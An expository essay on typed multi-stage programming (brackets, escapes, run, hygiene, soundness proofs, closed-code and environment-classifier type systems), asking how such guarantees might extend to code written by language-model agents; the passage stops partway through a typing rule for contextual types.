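# Typed multi-stage programming as a way to constrain generated code

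## Programs that write programs, and what it means to constrain them

In multi-stage programming, one program writes another, and the compiler checks the written code in advance. A program that writes another program is a *generator*, and its output is the *generated program*. Every compiler is a generator, and so is Yacc, a tool that reads the grammar of a language and writes C code to parse it. A website that assembles a database query from a visitor's search terms contains a small generator. Before a generator runs, multi-stage languages such as MetaML and MetaOCaml offer a guarantee about every program it could write. Language models now write a great deal of code too, so it matters in practice how far this kind of guarantee can extend to their output. That question is harder because nobody can type-check a language model.

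### Code as text

The simplest way to write a generator is to treat code as text and join strings. The following line is in OCaml, a functional language with a strict type checker, where the sign `^` joins two strings:

```
let square e = e ^ " * " ^ e
```

Given the text `7`, the generator `square` returns the text `7 * 7`. OCaml gives `square` a *static type*, which is a type the compiler works out before the program runs. That type is `string -> string`, meaning that `square` takes text and returns text. It doesn't show that the text stands for a program.

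Other inputs can produce faulty code. If the input is the text `"cat"`, quotation marks included, the output is `"cat" * "cat"`, which is a type error because it multiplies two pieces of text. If the input is `count`, the output is `count * count`, and there may be no variable named `count` where that code is used. OCaml accepts the generator anyway, and both mistakes stay hidden until someone compiles the output. In a language like Python, which checks types and looks up names only during execution, they stay hidden until the faulty line runs. The input `1 + 2` is in one way worse, because its output, `1 + 2 * 1 + 2`, compiles and runs but gives 5 instead of 9, the square of 1 + 2.

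Smaragdakis, Biboudis and Fourtounis argue in *Structured Program Generation Techniques* that compiling the generated code is not enough, because the mistake lies in the generator, which may have passed all its author's tests. They describe a generator that writes the declaration of a variable `i` when its input meets one condition, and writes `i++`, which adds one to `i`, when its input meets another. Any input that meets only the second condition yields a program that uses `i` without declaring it. If the author never tried such an input before shipping the generator, somebody else will get an error message about code they did not write. They consider it better to check the generator once and have the result hold for all its inputs.

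Building syntax trees instead of text solves part of the problem. A syntax tree is a data structure with one kind of node for a variable, another for a function call, and so on. *Multi-Stage Programming* (Taha, 1999), the doctoral thesis on MetaML, gives the example of `f (,y)`, a malformed fragment that a string can hold but no tree can represent. But all the trees share one type, whether they stand for a number, a function or nonsense, so a generator can still build `(a,b) (c,d)`, which applies one pair to another as if the first pair were a function. The programmer also still has to make sure that each variable name refers to the intended variable.

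### Brackets, escapes and run

MetaOCaml is an extension of OCaml with a notation for code. A *bracket*, written `.<e>.`, quotes the expression `e` instead of running it. An *escape*, written `.~e`, may appear only inside a bracket; it computes a piece of code now and inserts it at that point. *Run*, written `Runcode.run`, compiles a piece of code and executes it while the program is still going. With these, the squaring generator and one use of it take two lines, much like an example in Taha (2004), *A Gentle Introduction to Multi-stage Programming*:

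```
let square e = .<.~e * .~e>.
let nine = Runcode.run (square .<1 + 2>.)
```

`square` receives the quoted expression `1 + 2` and inserts it twice, which gives the code `(1 + 2) * (1 + 2)`. Run then compiles and executes that code, and the result is 9. The parentheses are correct because an escape inserts a whole expression, whereas the earlier generator pasted characters.

The larger change is that `square` now has the type `int code -> int code`, where `int code` is the type of code that would produce an integer. Every ordinary type has a corresponding *code type* like this one. If a programmer writes `square .<"cat">.`, the compiler rejects the generator because the quoted expression would produce a string. It also rejects `square .<count>.` unless the program has declared `count`. The compiler now reports both errors when it compiles the generator, before any generated program exists.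 According to Kiselyov's *MetaOCaml Theory and Implementation* (2023), the language ensures that generated code is well-formed, well-scoped and well-typed. *Well-scoped* means that every variable refers to its intended binding, so no variable is unbound.

A *stage* is one of the successive times at which parts of a program run. The generator runs at the first stage and its output at the next. The standard illustration is a function that raises a number to a power:

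```
let rec power n x =
  if n = 0 then .<1>. else .<.~x * .~(power (n-1) x)>.
let cube = .<fun x -> .~(power 3 .<x>.)>.
```

The exponent is known at the first stage, but the number `x` is not. The test `n = 0` and the recursive calls therefore all happen during generation, and the generated program, `fun x -> x * (x * (x * 1))`, contains only the multiplications. Brackets can nest, so a generator can write generators, but Kiselyov finds hardly any realistic programs that need more than one later stage.

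Staging restricts what a generator can produce. Smaragdakis and colleagues point out that staging gets its safety by mapping each piece of the generated program to a fragment visible in the generator's own source, where the ordinary type checker can examine it. For example, a statement in the generator cannot emit an arbitrary number of new declarations, which a string-joining generator can do easily but with no assurance that the result is safe.

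### Hygiene

Inserted code brings variable names with it, and names can collide. The documentation of *ppx_stage*, an OCaml add-on modeled on MetaOCaml, has a compact example, which looks like this in MetaOCaml notation:

```
let const v = .<fun x -> .~v>.
let k = .<fun x -> .~(const .<x>.)>.
```

The generator `const` takes a piece of code and writes a function that ignores its argument and returns the value of that code. The second line uses `const` inside a function that has its own `x`. The resulting function should take two arguments and return the first, so applying it to 1 and 2 should give 1. If `const` built code by joining strings, the result would be `fun x -> fun x -> x`. The last `x` refers to the nearest binding, so the function returns 2. No compiler will report an error, because the program is well-typed and every variable has a binding, even though the last `x` has the wrong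 one.

*Hygiene* is the property that names in inserted code and names in the surrounding code do not capture each other. MetaOCaml achieves it by renaming variables as it generates code, so the output looks something like `fun x_1 -> fun x_2 -> x_1`.

Choosing distinctive names by hand is not enough to prevent name collisions. In his tutorial, Taha gives a recursive generator whose source contains the binding `fun x` once but whose output contains it three times, nested. With renaming, the output evaluates to 7, as does the program with its brackets and escapes erased. Without renaming, every `x` would refer to the innermost binding and the answer would be 4. The colliding names are all copies of one name in the source, so the renaming has to happen during generation.

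### Where staging came from

The notation comes from logic, where the philosopher W. V. Quine devised quasi-quotation marks to separate a formula from talk about formulas. The programming language Lisp later adopted the idea. In Lisp, a back-quote turns an expression into a list of symbols, a comma marks a slot to fill, and a function named `eval` executes the list. A function can return the list `(+ 1 1)`, for example, and `eval` turns it into 2. Taha's thesis recounts that Lisp programmers found this useful but troublesome, because the symbols in a quoted list are not tied to the definitions visible where the programmer wrote them. The designers of Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, developed hygienic macros to deal with the resulting name clashes. MetaML's bracket, escape and run correspond closely to back-quote, comma and `eval`, but MetaML adds static types and a rule that a quoted variable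 keeps the binding it had where it was written.

The other ancestor is partial evaluation, a technique for speeding up a program when some of its inputs are known early. In a common kind of partial evaluator, an analysis marks the computations that depend only on the early inputs, and a specializer then performs them and emits code for the rest. In *Multi-Stage Programming with Explicit Annotations*, which introduced MetaML in the late 1990s, Taha and Sheard observed that the marked program is itself a two-stage program. They proposed that programmers write the marks by hand, since an automatic analysis can only approximate what the programmer knows. MetaML's "run" construct let programmers execute the generated code immediately.

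The main attraction of staging was speed. In his tutorial, Taha builds an interpreter for a toy language, and a factorial program runs about 20 times slower in it than the same program written directly in OCaml. After he adds brackets and escapes, the interpreter emits the OCaml factorial function that a programmer would have written by hand.

The interest in proof had a different source. In *Multi-Stage Programming*, a paper on the axioms and type safety of MetaML, Taha, Benaissa and Sheard argue that formal analysis has to establish the properties of generated code because such systems run code "never inspected by human eyes". They wanted to know in advance that a generator produces only type-correct programs, that those programs refer only to names in scope, and that local names do not accidentally hide global ones. The string-joining generators above guarantee none of these properties.

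*Type soundness* means that programs the type checker accepts never commit certain faults when they run. In an ordinary language, one such fault is using a number as a function. A staged language adds others, such as escaping something that is not code or using a variable at a stage before it has a value. Taha and colleagues were unable to prove soundness for their first type system, and further work revealed subtleties they had missed. Their revised proof for a core of MetaML shows that each step of evaluation keeps a well-typed program well-typed and that no faulty program has a type, so evaluating a well-typed program never leads to a fault. *Contextual MetaML* (2026) still describes this once-and-for-all guarantee as the distinctive feature of such languages, though it also presents a MetaOCaml program in which mutable storage lets a variable escape its scope.

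### Code-writing agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and a code-writing agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The agent sends the model a task and some files, then saves part of the reply as source code or executes it as a command. It sends the output and any error messages back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. In the vocabulary above, this is a generator that produces code as strings, and it does so faster than anyone can read them. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that an agent can produce a thousand lines in less time than he needs to read a paragraph. The concern behind MetaML, that code runs without anyone having read it, therefore applies again on a far larger scale.

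Practice has already moved that way. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws his earlier advice to review every generated line, though he still wants some review of every change and a person who answers for the decision to ship it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with care.

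MetaML's method does not apply directly to language models. Its type checker can guarantee that every output of `square` is well typed because it can check the source of `square`, which is one typed line. A language model has no comparable source, since its behavior depends on billions of numerical weights, and no type checker can derive from them what text the model will produce.

The surrounding program, however, may still be typed. In `.<fun x -> .~(...)>.`, the code around the gap determines what type the missing piece must have and which names it may use. A programmer could let a model write that piece, as long as something checks the text before it becomes part of a running program. The requirements might also cover which files the new code may open or what result it must compute. The question is whether a programmer can attach a specification to the place where code is generated so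 that only generated code that meets the specification can run.

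## How a type for code covers every program a generator can produce

MetaOCaml checks a generator by giving every part of it a level as well as a type. The *level* of an expression is the number of brackets around it minus the number of escapes. In `.<fun x -> .~(f .<x>.)>.`, the function being generated is at level 1, `f` is at level 0 because the escape cancels the bracket, and the last `x` is at level 1. The generator evaluates only what is at level 0, and anything higher is code to run later. Levels are needed because a type alone can't show whether a value will exist when the program needs it.

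### The typing rules

A type system is a set of rules for deriving statements called judgments. In the notation of Kiselyov, slightly simplified, the judgment for a staged language is

```
Γ ⊢ₙ e : t
```

This means that, given the variables in Γ, the expression `e` at level n has type `t`. Γ (gamma) is the *environment*, which lists every variable in scope with its type and the level at which it was declared. In each of the three main rules, if the checker can establish what is above the line, it may conclude what is below.

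```
 Γ lists x : t at level m,  m ≤ n
----------------------------------  (variable)
            Γ ⊢ₙ x : t

           Γ ⊢ₙ₊₁ e : t
----------------------------------  (bracket)
        Γ ⊢ₙ .<e>. : t code

          Γ ⊢ₙ e : t code
----------------------------------  (escape)
           Γ ⊢ₙ₊₁ .~e : t
```

The bracket rule means that if `e` has type `t` one level up, then the quoted `e` has type `t code` at the current level. Conversely, the escape rule means that if `e` has type `t code` at the current level, then `.~e` has type `t` one level up. No rule gives a type to an escape at level 0, so an escape outside all brackets is an error. The variable rule lets a program use a variable only at the level of its declaration or higher.

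The remaining rules are those of ordinary OCaml with a level attached. For example, checking a function at level n adds its parameter to the environment at level n. Kiselyov notes that this is convenient for implementers because most of an existing type checker can stay as it is.

Taha and Sheard illustrate the restriction on variables with a wrongly staged addition, which in MetaOCaml notation is `fun a -> .<fun b -> .~(a + b)>.`. The escape makes the addition happen while the generator runs, but `b` has no value until somebody calls the generated function. Because `b` is declared at level 1 and used at level 0, the variable rule does not apply and the checker rejects the program.

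### Using an earlier value in later code

The variable rule requires only m ≤ n, not m = n, so later code may mention earlier values. Taha and Sheard call this *cross-stage persistence*, and none of the earlier staged languages they compared with MetaML had it. Kiselyov (2017) points out in *Generating Code with Polymorphic let* that even `.<1 + 2>.` relies on it, because the plus sign refers to an addition function that exists at level 0.

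Values that the generator computes can persist into the generated code too. The expression `let a = 1 + 4 in .<72 + a>.` produces code that adds 72 to the constant 5. If the surrounding program later defines another `a`, the code still uses 5, because it contains the value and not the name.

If the program runs the code itself, the code can refer to the value in the generator's memory. If the program saves the code to a file, that memory will be gone by the time anyone uses the code, so the system has to write a copy of the value into the file. This is easy for a number like 5 but hard for a function. Taha and Sheard accepted that, as a result, MetaML code could not in general be printed on one machine and compiled on another.

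*Refined^2 Environment Classifiers* (Murase and Igarashi, 2026) uses a more restrictive design, in which code keeps the variable's name and looks up its value only when the code runs. The type system rejects `fun x -> .<x>.`, which MetaML accepts, because the function would return code that mentions `x` to a place where `x` no longer exists.

### The power function, checked once

The previous section's power generator multiplied by `x` once for every unit of the exponent. A better version, adapted from the example in the release announcement *ANN: Brand-new BER MetaOCaml for OCaml 4.00.1* (2013), halves even exponents and squares the result:

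```
let square y = y * y
let rec spower n x =
  match n with
  | 0 -> .<1>.
  | _ when n mod 2 = 0 -> .<square .~(spower (n/2) x)>.
  | _ -> .<.~x * .~(spower (n-1) x)>.
```

OCaml takes the first case that fits in a `match`, and `_` fits any exponent. `spower` has type `int -> int code -> int code`. It takes an integer available now and the code of an integer available later, and it returns the code of an integer.

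To confirm this type, the checker puts `n : int` and `x : int code` into the environment at level 0. Because `spower` calls itself, the checker also assumes that `spower` has the type above, and then verifies that the body fits the assumption. The body has three branches:

- `.<1>.` has type `int code` by the bracket rule, since 1 is an integer.
- In `.<square .~(spower (n/2) x)>.`, the recursive call has type `int code` by assumption, so the escape gives an `int` at level 1. The function `square` expects an `int`, and it may appear at level 1 because its declaration is at level 0. The result is an `int`, and the bracket makes it an `int code`.
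- In the last branch both escapes give an `int` at level 1. Their product is an `int`, so the whole branch is again an `int code`.

All three branches match the assumed type, which completes the check. The checker has not chosen an exponent or run any part of the function.

Generation for exponent 3 then goes as follows:

```
   spower 3 .<x>.
=  .<x * .~(spower 2 .<x>.)>.
=  .<x * square .~(spower 1 .<x>.)>.
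=  .<x * square (x * .~(spower 0 .<x>.))>.
=  .<x * square (x * 1)>.
```

The programmer supplies the surrounding function by writing `.<fun x -> .~(spower 3 .<x>.)>.`, which produces

```
fun x_1 -> x_1 * square (x_1 * 1)
```

This gives 2 × 2², or 8, when applied to 2. The tests on `n` and the recursive calls are gone. In the announcement's printout for exponent 7, a comment marks each `square` as a cross-stage persistent value. The announcement compares such values to references to an external library.

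Now suppose that a programmer adds a special case for an exponent that looks too large, just below the case for 0:

```
  | 1000 -> .<"too large">.
```

A string-joining generator with this mistake would pass its tests for 3, 7 and 999. It would fail for 1000 and also for 2000, where the text would become the argument of `square`. MetaOCaml rejects the definition immediately, because one branch has type `string code` and the others have type `int code`.

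The levels catch a different mistake. In `.<fun n -> fun x -> .~(spower n .<x>.)>.`, the exponent `n` is a parameter of the generated function, so it has no value yet when the generator needs it to decide how many multiplications to write. Since `n` is declared at level 1 and used at level 0, the checker rejects this program as well.

### The theorem and its proof

Taha and colleagues proved the guarantee for a side-effect-free core of MetaML. A well-typed program in this language either runs forever or finishes with a value of the same type. If the type is `int code`, the value is code for a well-typed integer expression.

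The proof begins by showing that no step of evaluation changes a program's type. The important step for staging inserts code by turning `.~.<e>.` into `e`. Suppose `.~.<e>.` has type `t` at level n+1. This type can only come from the escape rule, so `.<e>.` must have type `t code` at level n. That type can only come from the bracket rule, so `e` must have type `t` at level n+1, the same type and level as before the step. A function call replaces a parameter with its argument. If the parameter occurs inside a bracket, the argument moves up a level, and a separate lemma shows that a well-typed value stays well-typed when it moves up.

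The other half of the proof shows that no faulty program has a type. Since a closed program without faults is either finished or able to take another step, a well-typed program can't get stuck.

A finished piece of code contains no unfilled escapes. If a finished piece of code `.<v>.` has type `int code`, the bracket rule implies that `v` is an `int` at level 1. When the program has only two stages, `v` is an ordinary expression of type `int` with no staging left in it.

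None of this depends on the exponent. `spower` produces a different program for every natural number, and these programs can be arbitrarily long, but each consists of copies of three fragments in the source. The type checker has checked each fragment along with the type of every gap in it, and the generator can fill a gap only with code of that type. If each generation step is safe, then by induction any number of steps is safe.

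Researchers have recently used proof assistants, programs that verify proofs mechanically, to check theorems of this kind. Murase and Igarashi used one, Rocq, to show that their generated code can be extracted as a standalone, well-typed program. *Mechanised Semantics of Multi-stage Programming* (Li, Kramarz and colleagues, 2026) also gives a mechanised account that includes type soundness.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

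The theorem holds only if the generator doesn't use side effects such as mutable storage, which can carry a variable out of its scope, and the program never runs code that still has free variables.

The guarantee also assumes that brackets are the only source of code. If OCaml had a function that turned any string into an `int code`, a value of that type could contain text that was never type-checked. Values that persist from an earlier stage must also still exist, with the same types, when the later code runs. For MetaML, Taha and Sheard explicitly assume that the computing environment does not change between stages.

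The type does not guarantee that the generator terminates. With exponent −1, `spower` never reaches its base case, so it never produces a program. A generated program may also run forever or compute the wrong result. If the programmer had typed `+` instead of `*` in the last branch, `spower` would have the same type but would generate an incorrect program for every positive exponent.

Staging can even introduce errors into a correct program. Tan and Wei (2026), in *When Do Staging Annotations Preserve Semantics?*, start from a power function that keeps its running product in a mutable cell, which the caller creates with `ref 1`. They then add brackets and escapes in the obvious places. The generator has the right type, but the argument it receives is now the quoted expression `ref 1`, and it copies that expression to every place where the original used the cell. For exponent 2 the output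 is

```
fun x ->
  (ref 1) := x * !(ref 1);
  (ref 1) := x * !(ref 1);
  !(ref 1)
```

Here `!` reads a cell and `:=` writes to it. Every `ref 1` creates a new cell, so each product goes into a cell that nothing reads, and the function returns 1 for every `x`. The type checker accepts the code because it is well-typed and well-scoped.

The usual remedy is *let-insertion*, in which the generator gives an effectful piece of code a name, emits it once and refers to the name afterwards. Tan and Wei designed two small languages that do this automatically. They proved in the proof assistant Lean 4 that whenever a well-typed generator in either language produces code, the code behaves exactly like the original program with its staging marks erased. The restriction is that the generated program may use mutable cells but the generator may not. Their theorem is considerably stronger than type soundness,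 but it requires an unstaged program as the reference for what the output should do.

### How BER MetaOCaml builds code

BER MetaOCaml is the implementation that Kiselyov maintains. Its compiler removes brackets and escapes by translating them into calls to ordinary functions that build code. The main ones have these types:

```
lift : t -> t code
mkid : string -> t code
mka  : (t2 -> t1) code -> t2 code -> t1 code
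mkl  : (t2 code -> t1 code) -> (t2 -> t1) code
```

`lift` turns a value into code, and `mkid` makes a reference to a named library function. `mka` builds a function call, and its type requires code for a function and code for a suitable argument. `mkl` builds a function by creating a fresh variable name, passing the code of that variable to its argument, and wrapping the result in `fun`. `mkl` therefore does the renaming that keeps MetaOCaml hygienic.

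Under this translation the last branch of `spower` becomes

```
mka (mka (mkid "*") x) (spower (n-1) x)
```

and `.<fun x -> .~(spower 3 .<x>.)>.` becomes `mkl (fun x -> spower 3 x)`. In the second case, a quoted variable of type `int` has become an ordinary variable of type `int code`. Kiselyov states as a theorem that the translation always yields a well-typed program in plain OCaml. The rest of the OCaml compiler can then process it without modification, and programs that use no staging pay nothing.

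The version he published in 2023 performs the translation during type checking and treats all later stages alike. He found this so surprising that he wrote the paper to convince himself it was right. He then copied the paper's pseudo-code almost literally into OCaml, and the resulting code passed MetaOCaml's whole test suite on the first attempt.

The translation also shows that a user has to trust the implementation of `mka`. Its type specifies that the result is a correct function call, but if a bug inside `mka` swapped the function and the argument, every generator that used it would still type-check. The theorem is about a small formal language, so users of the real system have to trust its large type checker, library of code-building functions, compiler and linker.

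MetaOCaml, as *The MetaOCaml files* describes it, type-checked generated code each time a program ran it, which would be unnecessary if the theorem carried over completely. OCaml's compiler works on a syntax tree in which every node carries its type and its environment, and when a generator inserts a fragment under a new variable, all the environments in the fragment have to change. It was simpler to generate an untyped tree and call the type checker again. This second check also caught some, but not all, of the errors that arise from side effects. Kiselyov and Shan found generated code that passed the check and then crashed.

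Checking the generated code again creates other problems. In one example, a program defines a type with the constructor `Foo`, quotes `Foo`, then defines a second type that also has a constructor `Foo` and quotes that one too. A pair of the two quotations prints as `(Foo, Foo)`, although the two names refer to different types. To check such code correctly, the system must keep the type definitions that were in scope where each piece originated. The 2013 release avoided the problem by allowing quoted code to use only constructors from separately compiled modules, whose compiled descriptions must be available when the program runs.

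Type-checking the generator covers every program it can produce, but relies on everything between the generator's source and the finished code. Checking the output covers one program at a time and happens only after that program has been generated, but it works however the code was produced, even if the generator had no type.

### Running the generator during compilation

A MetaOCaml program can generate code while it is running, so the exponent could be a number that a user has just typed in. Several other languages run the generator during compilation and insert its output into the program being compiled. *MacoCaml* (Xie, White and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two families of systems and adds a compile-time one to OCaml.

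In MacoCaml, a definition that begins with `macro` is available during compilation, and one that begins with `let` is available when the program runs. According to *Safe and Efficient Generic Functions with MacoCaml*, its quotations have the same strong guarantees as MetaOCaml's. They look slightly different, with `<< e >>` for a bracket and `$e` for an escape. If `spower` were a macro, a programmer could write

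```
let cube x = $(spower 3 << x >>)
```

and the compiler would replace the right-hand side with the multiplications. The exponent has to be known at compile time, but the finished program needs no compiler inside it and has no run operation to misuse.

MetaOCaml's code type `int code` corresponds to `Code Q Int` in Typed Template Haskell and `Expr[Int]` in Scala 3. Typed Template Haskell generates code at compile time, as do Scala 3's macros. Scala 3 also has a separate library for generating and running code during execution.

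The advance guarantee is less essential in compile-time systems, because the compiler can check the generated code before anybody runs it. The original, untyped Template Haskell relies on this check. Kiselyov objects in his 2017 paper that the programmer then gets an error message about generated code, which is typically large and hard to read, after the generator has finished and its state can no longer be inspected. With typed quotations, the error appears when the generator's author compiles the generator. The guarantee matters more for code generated at run time, because a fault in that code shows up only after the program is in use.

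### When the output is in another language

In all these systems the generator and its output are in the same language. This saves a great deal of work because OCaml's type checker, for example, already has rules for everything that can appear inside a bracket. But many generators produce code in a different language from their own. A scientific library may need C, and a program that runs on a graphics card needs that card's language. Code-writing agents often produce shell commands, database queries in SQL, or Python, regardless of the language the surrounding program is in.

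Mainland (2012), in *Explicitly Heterogeneous Metaprogramming with MetaHaskell*, extends the guarantee to this case. MetaHaskell is an extension of the functional language Haskell that accepts plug-ins for target languages. Mainland wrote three: a small relative of OCaml, a variant in which a program can require that a variable be used exactly once, and a subset of C. His power function builds a list of C statements and places them in a C function. For exponent 3 the result is

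```
double pown(double x) {
  double r;
  r = x;
  r = r * r;
  r *= x;
  return r;
}
```

MetaHaskell compiles this function at run time and returns a pointer to it, which the Haskell program can call.

The type of each generated statement includes the variables it needs:

```
{double x; double r} γ ▷ void
```

This describes a statement that returns nothing and is valid wherever C variables `x` and `r` of type `double` exist. γ stands for any other variables in scope, so the same statement can be used in many different functions. The enclosing C function must declare everything its statements use. If the programmer forgets the line `double r;`, MetaHaskell reports an error when it compiles the generator, before anyone has supplied an exponent.

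Adding a new target language requires a parser for quoted fragments and a way to include the target's types in Haskell's types. Haskell's type checker must also generalize over the target's type variables and pass on facts about which types must be equal. In Mainland's experience, this requires few changes to Haskell itself.

Most of the effort goes into the target language's type checker. An ordinary checker computes a type from a list of declared variables, but a checker for isolated fragments must work out the list as well. For example, given the fragment `(f 1, f True)`, it must record that `f` has to accept both a number and a truth value. It must also allow for requirements from code that will fill the fragment's gaps later. Mainland conjectures that this is possible only for type systems in which the form of each expression determines which rule applies.

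MetaHaskell does not provide hygiene, and it has no facility for inventing fresh names, so its output can still contain silent name collisions.

The approach can be no stronger than the target language's type system. SQL is a fairly good candidate, because a query's tables and columns could take the place of `x` and `r` above. The type would then be valid for only one version of the database, and renaming a column between the check and the query would invalidate it, much as a changed environment would in MetaML. Python makes type annotations optional and looks up names during execution, so a plug-in would have to use a stricter subset, as Mainland did for C. In a shell script, nearly everything is text. A command that deletes a temporary file would have the same type as one that deletes a home directory, so proving that every generated command is well-typed would not distinguish them.

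## Unbound variables: when generated code may be run

The soundness theorem for MetaML assumes that a program never runs code that still has free variables. The type `int code` can't enforce this because it includes both *closed code*, which binds every variable it mentions, and *open code*, which mentions at least one variable bound outside it. A program can run closed code at any time, but open code has no value until something supplies the missing variables. For example, `.<1 + 2>.` is closed, and the `.<x>.` available to the generator inside `.<fun x -> .~(...)>.` is open, but both have type `int code`.

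### How running open code fails

Suppose that run had the obvious typing rule:

```
      Γ ⊢ₙ e : t code
---------------------------   (naive run)
   Γ ⊢ₙ Runcode.run e : t
```

The checker would then accept this program:

```
let bad = .<fun x -> .~(let v = Runcode.run .<x + 1>. in .<v>.)>.
```

The function declares `x` at level 1 and uses it at level 1, inside the inner bracket, so `.<x + 1>.` has type `int code`. Running it gives an `int`, named `v`. Since `v` comes from an earlier stage, `.<v>.` has type `int code`, and the escape can insert it into the function. The whole program gets type `(int -> int) code`.

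When the program runs, the generator starts building a function and picks a fresh name for its parameter, say `x_1`. To fill the gap in the body, it must compile and execute `x_1 + 1`. But `x_1` gets a value only when somebody calls the function, and the generator hasn't finished building that function, so the addition can't happen. The levels catch the simpler mistake `.<fun b -> .~(a + b)>.` because `b` itself appears at level 0. In `bad`, the variable stays inside a bracket, and `run` brings the code down to level 0.

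*ML-Like Inference for Classifiers* (Calcagno, Moggi and Taha, 2004) reports that MetaOCaml raised an exception when a program tried to run open code. The exception stops the computation, but only after the program is in use. Banning open code would be too strict, because the power generator has to pass `.<x>.` around.

A type checker can also reject code that is safe to run. In *An Idealized MetaML*, Moggi, Taha and colleagues show a session that generates the cube function, applies it to 2 and names the resulting code `program`, which is `(fun a -> a * (a * (a * 1))) 2`. This code is closed and safe to run, but MetaML's basic type system rejects `run program` because the type of `program` doesn't record that the code is closed. The implementation got around this with a special rule for top-level definitions, which Moggi and colleagues consider ad hoc. A better solution is to put this information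 in the type.

### Closed code only

In the 1990s, Davies and Pfenning designed a calculus with a type for closed code only. They based it on S4, a logic of necessity in which □A means that A is true without any assumptions about the current situation. When propositions are read as types and proofs as programs, `□int` is the type of code that can produce an integer without any variables from its surroundings.

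The calculus keeps two environments. Γ lists ordinary variables, and Δ lists variables that stand for pieces of closed code. The rule for quoting is

```
     Δ; · ⊢ e : t
----------------------   (box)
   Δ; Γ ⊢ box e : □t
```

Here `box e` acts as a bracket, and the dot is an empty environment. The quoted expression must type-check without any of the variables in Γ. The checker therefore rejects `fun x -> box (x + 1)` and accepts `box (fun x -> x + 1)`, where the quoted code binds `x` itself.

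There is no escape. To combine pieces of code, a program writes `let box u = c in ...`, which gives the name `u` to the code inside `c` and adds `u` to Δ. If `u` then appears inside another box, it inserts the code, and if it appears outside every box, it executes the code. Run is therefore an ordinary function:

```
let eval c = let box u = c in u
```

Its type is `□t -> t`, and it is safe for every `t`. The faulty program above has no equivalent because no value can hold the code `x + 1` by itself.

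The disadvantage is the quality of the generated code. Without open code, the power generator has to build a complete function at every step:

```
let rec power n =
  if n = 0 then box (fun b -> 1)
  else let box u = power (n-1) in box (fun b -> b * u b)
```

For exponent 2, as Nanevski, Pfenning and Pientka (2005), in *Contextual Modal Type Theory*, show, the output is

```
fun b2 -> b2 * (fun b1 -> b1 * (fun b0 -> 1) b1) b2
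```

This computes the square correctly, but it makes two function calls that `fun b -> b * (b * 1)` would not need. The generator can't remove them because it doesn't evaluate anything inside a box. This is a considerable drawback, since speed was the main reason for staging.

### Open code without run

Davies made the opposite choice in his own calculus of the same period. It comes from *linear-time temporal logic*, in which time is a sequence of moments and ○A is true at one moment if A is true at the next. As a type, `○int` stands for code that will produce an integer at the next stage. `next` and `prev` correspond to bracket and escape. Tsukada and Igarashi give their rules in *A Logical Foundation for Environment Classifiers*, and these are the bracket and escape rules of the previous section with `○t` in place of `t code`. The variable rule is stricter than MetaML's, since a variable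 may appear only at the level where it was declared. A generator therefore can't insert a value it has computed just by mentioning a variable.

The original power generator works in this calculus, and its output contains only multiplications. But the calculus has no run. Tsukada and Igarashi point out that simply adding it would let programs execute code with unbound variables. Run also doesn't fit the logic, because its type would be `○t -> t`. As a proposition, this means that whatever is true at the next moment is true now, which is not a law of temporal logic.

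Moggi and colleagues combined the two types in one language, which they and others had been trying to do for over three years. In the notation used here, a program can turn `□t` into `t` by running the code, and it can turn `□t` into `○t` because closed code can be used anywhere open code can. No function turns `○t` into `t` or `□t`.

The cube example now passes the type checker, but the programmer has to declare that its code is closed. All four definitions in the example need a `box`, and two also need the `build` operation, which forces the generator to finish its work inside the box. Moggi and colleagues concede that the syntax is more verbose than MetaML's.

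### Environment classifiers

An *environment classifier* is a label in a code type that names the scope the code depends on. Taha and Nielsen proposed these labels in *Environment Classifiers* (2003) so that the type checker could track where each piece of code came from. Adding a label α changes the type `int code` to `int code^α`. Code of this type can contain unresolved variables only if their declarations carry the label α.

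Calcagno and colleagues simplified the system by adding a separate type for code that is safe to run, written `t runnable` here. Their main rules, in adapted notation, are

```
       Γ ⊢_Aα e : t
--------------------------   (bracket)
   Γ ⊢_A .<e>. : t code^α

 Γ ⊢_A e : t code^α      α does not occur in Γ, A or t
-------------------------------------------------------   (close)
            Γ ⊢_A close e : t runnable

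   Γ ⊢_A e : t runnable
--------------------------   (run)
     Γ ⊢_A run e : t
```

The level number has become a list A, with one label for each surrounding bracket. The close rule requires that α appear nowhere in the environment. The code then can't depend on any variable in α's scope, and the choice of α was arbitrary, so the code would fit any scope and is safe to run. In Taha and Nielsen's original version, runnable code has a type that begins with "for every α".

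In the faulty program, let α be the label of the outer bracket. The function adds `x` to the environment with that label, and `.<x + 1>.` has type `int code^α`. The close rule then fails because α occurs in the environment as the label of `x`. Giving the inner bracket a different label β wouldn't help, since a variable with label α can't appear directly in code with label β. The code `.<fun x -> x + 1>.` binds `x` itself. After the checker has finished with the function, the environment no longer contains α, so the code can be closed and run.

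This condition is weaker than closedness. In `fun n -> run (close .<%n + 1>.)`, where `%` marks a value that persists from an earlier stage, the quoted code mentions `n`, which is bound outside it, but `n` already has a value when the code runs. The close rule accepts the code because the declaration of `n` has no label. The S4 calculus rejects the corresponding `fun n -> box (n + 1)` because `n` is an ordinary variable.

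Programmers don't have to write the labels. Calcagno and colleagues found that type inference fails for Taha and Nielsen's full system because some programs have no most general type. They identified a smaller system in which the checker infers every label and implemented it in MetaOCaml, where the existing test suite passed without changes. Later versions of MetaOCaml dropped the labels and returned to checks during execution.

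Tsukada and Igarashi interpret a label logically as a sequence of steps, possibly empty, from one stage to a later one. Code that is valid for every label α must therefore be valid when α is empty, meaning at the current stage. A program in their calculus runs such code by replacing α with the empty sequence, so run doesn't need to be a separate construct. They proved that evaluation in this calculus preserves types and always terminates, but the calculus doesn't let code use arbitrary values from earlier stages.

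### Contextual types

A *contextual type* lists the free variables that a piece of code may mention, along with their types. `[x : int] int` is the type of code that produces an integer and may mention an integer variable `x`. Nanevski and colleagues obtained these types by generalizing S4. Ψ (psi) is the list in the brackets, and the two main rules are

```
         Δ; Ψ ⊢ e : t
--------------------------------   (quote)
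  Δ; Γ ⊢ box (Ψ => e) : [Ψ] t

 Δ lists u : t [Ψ]      Δ; Γ ⊢ σ : Ψ
--------------------------------------   (use)
           Δ; Γ ⊢ u[σ] : t
```

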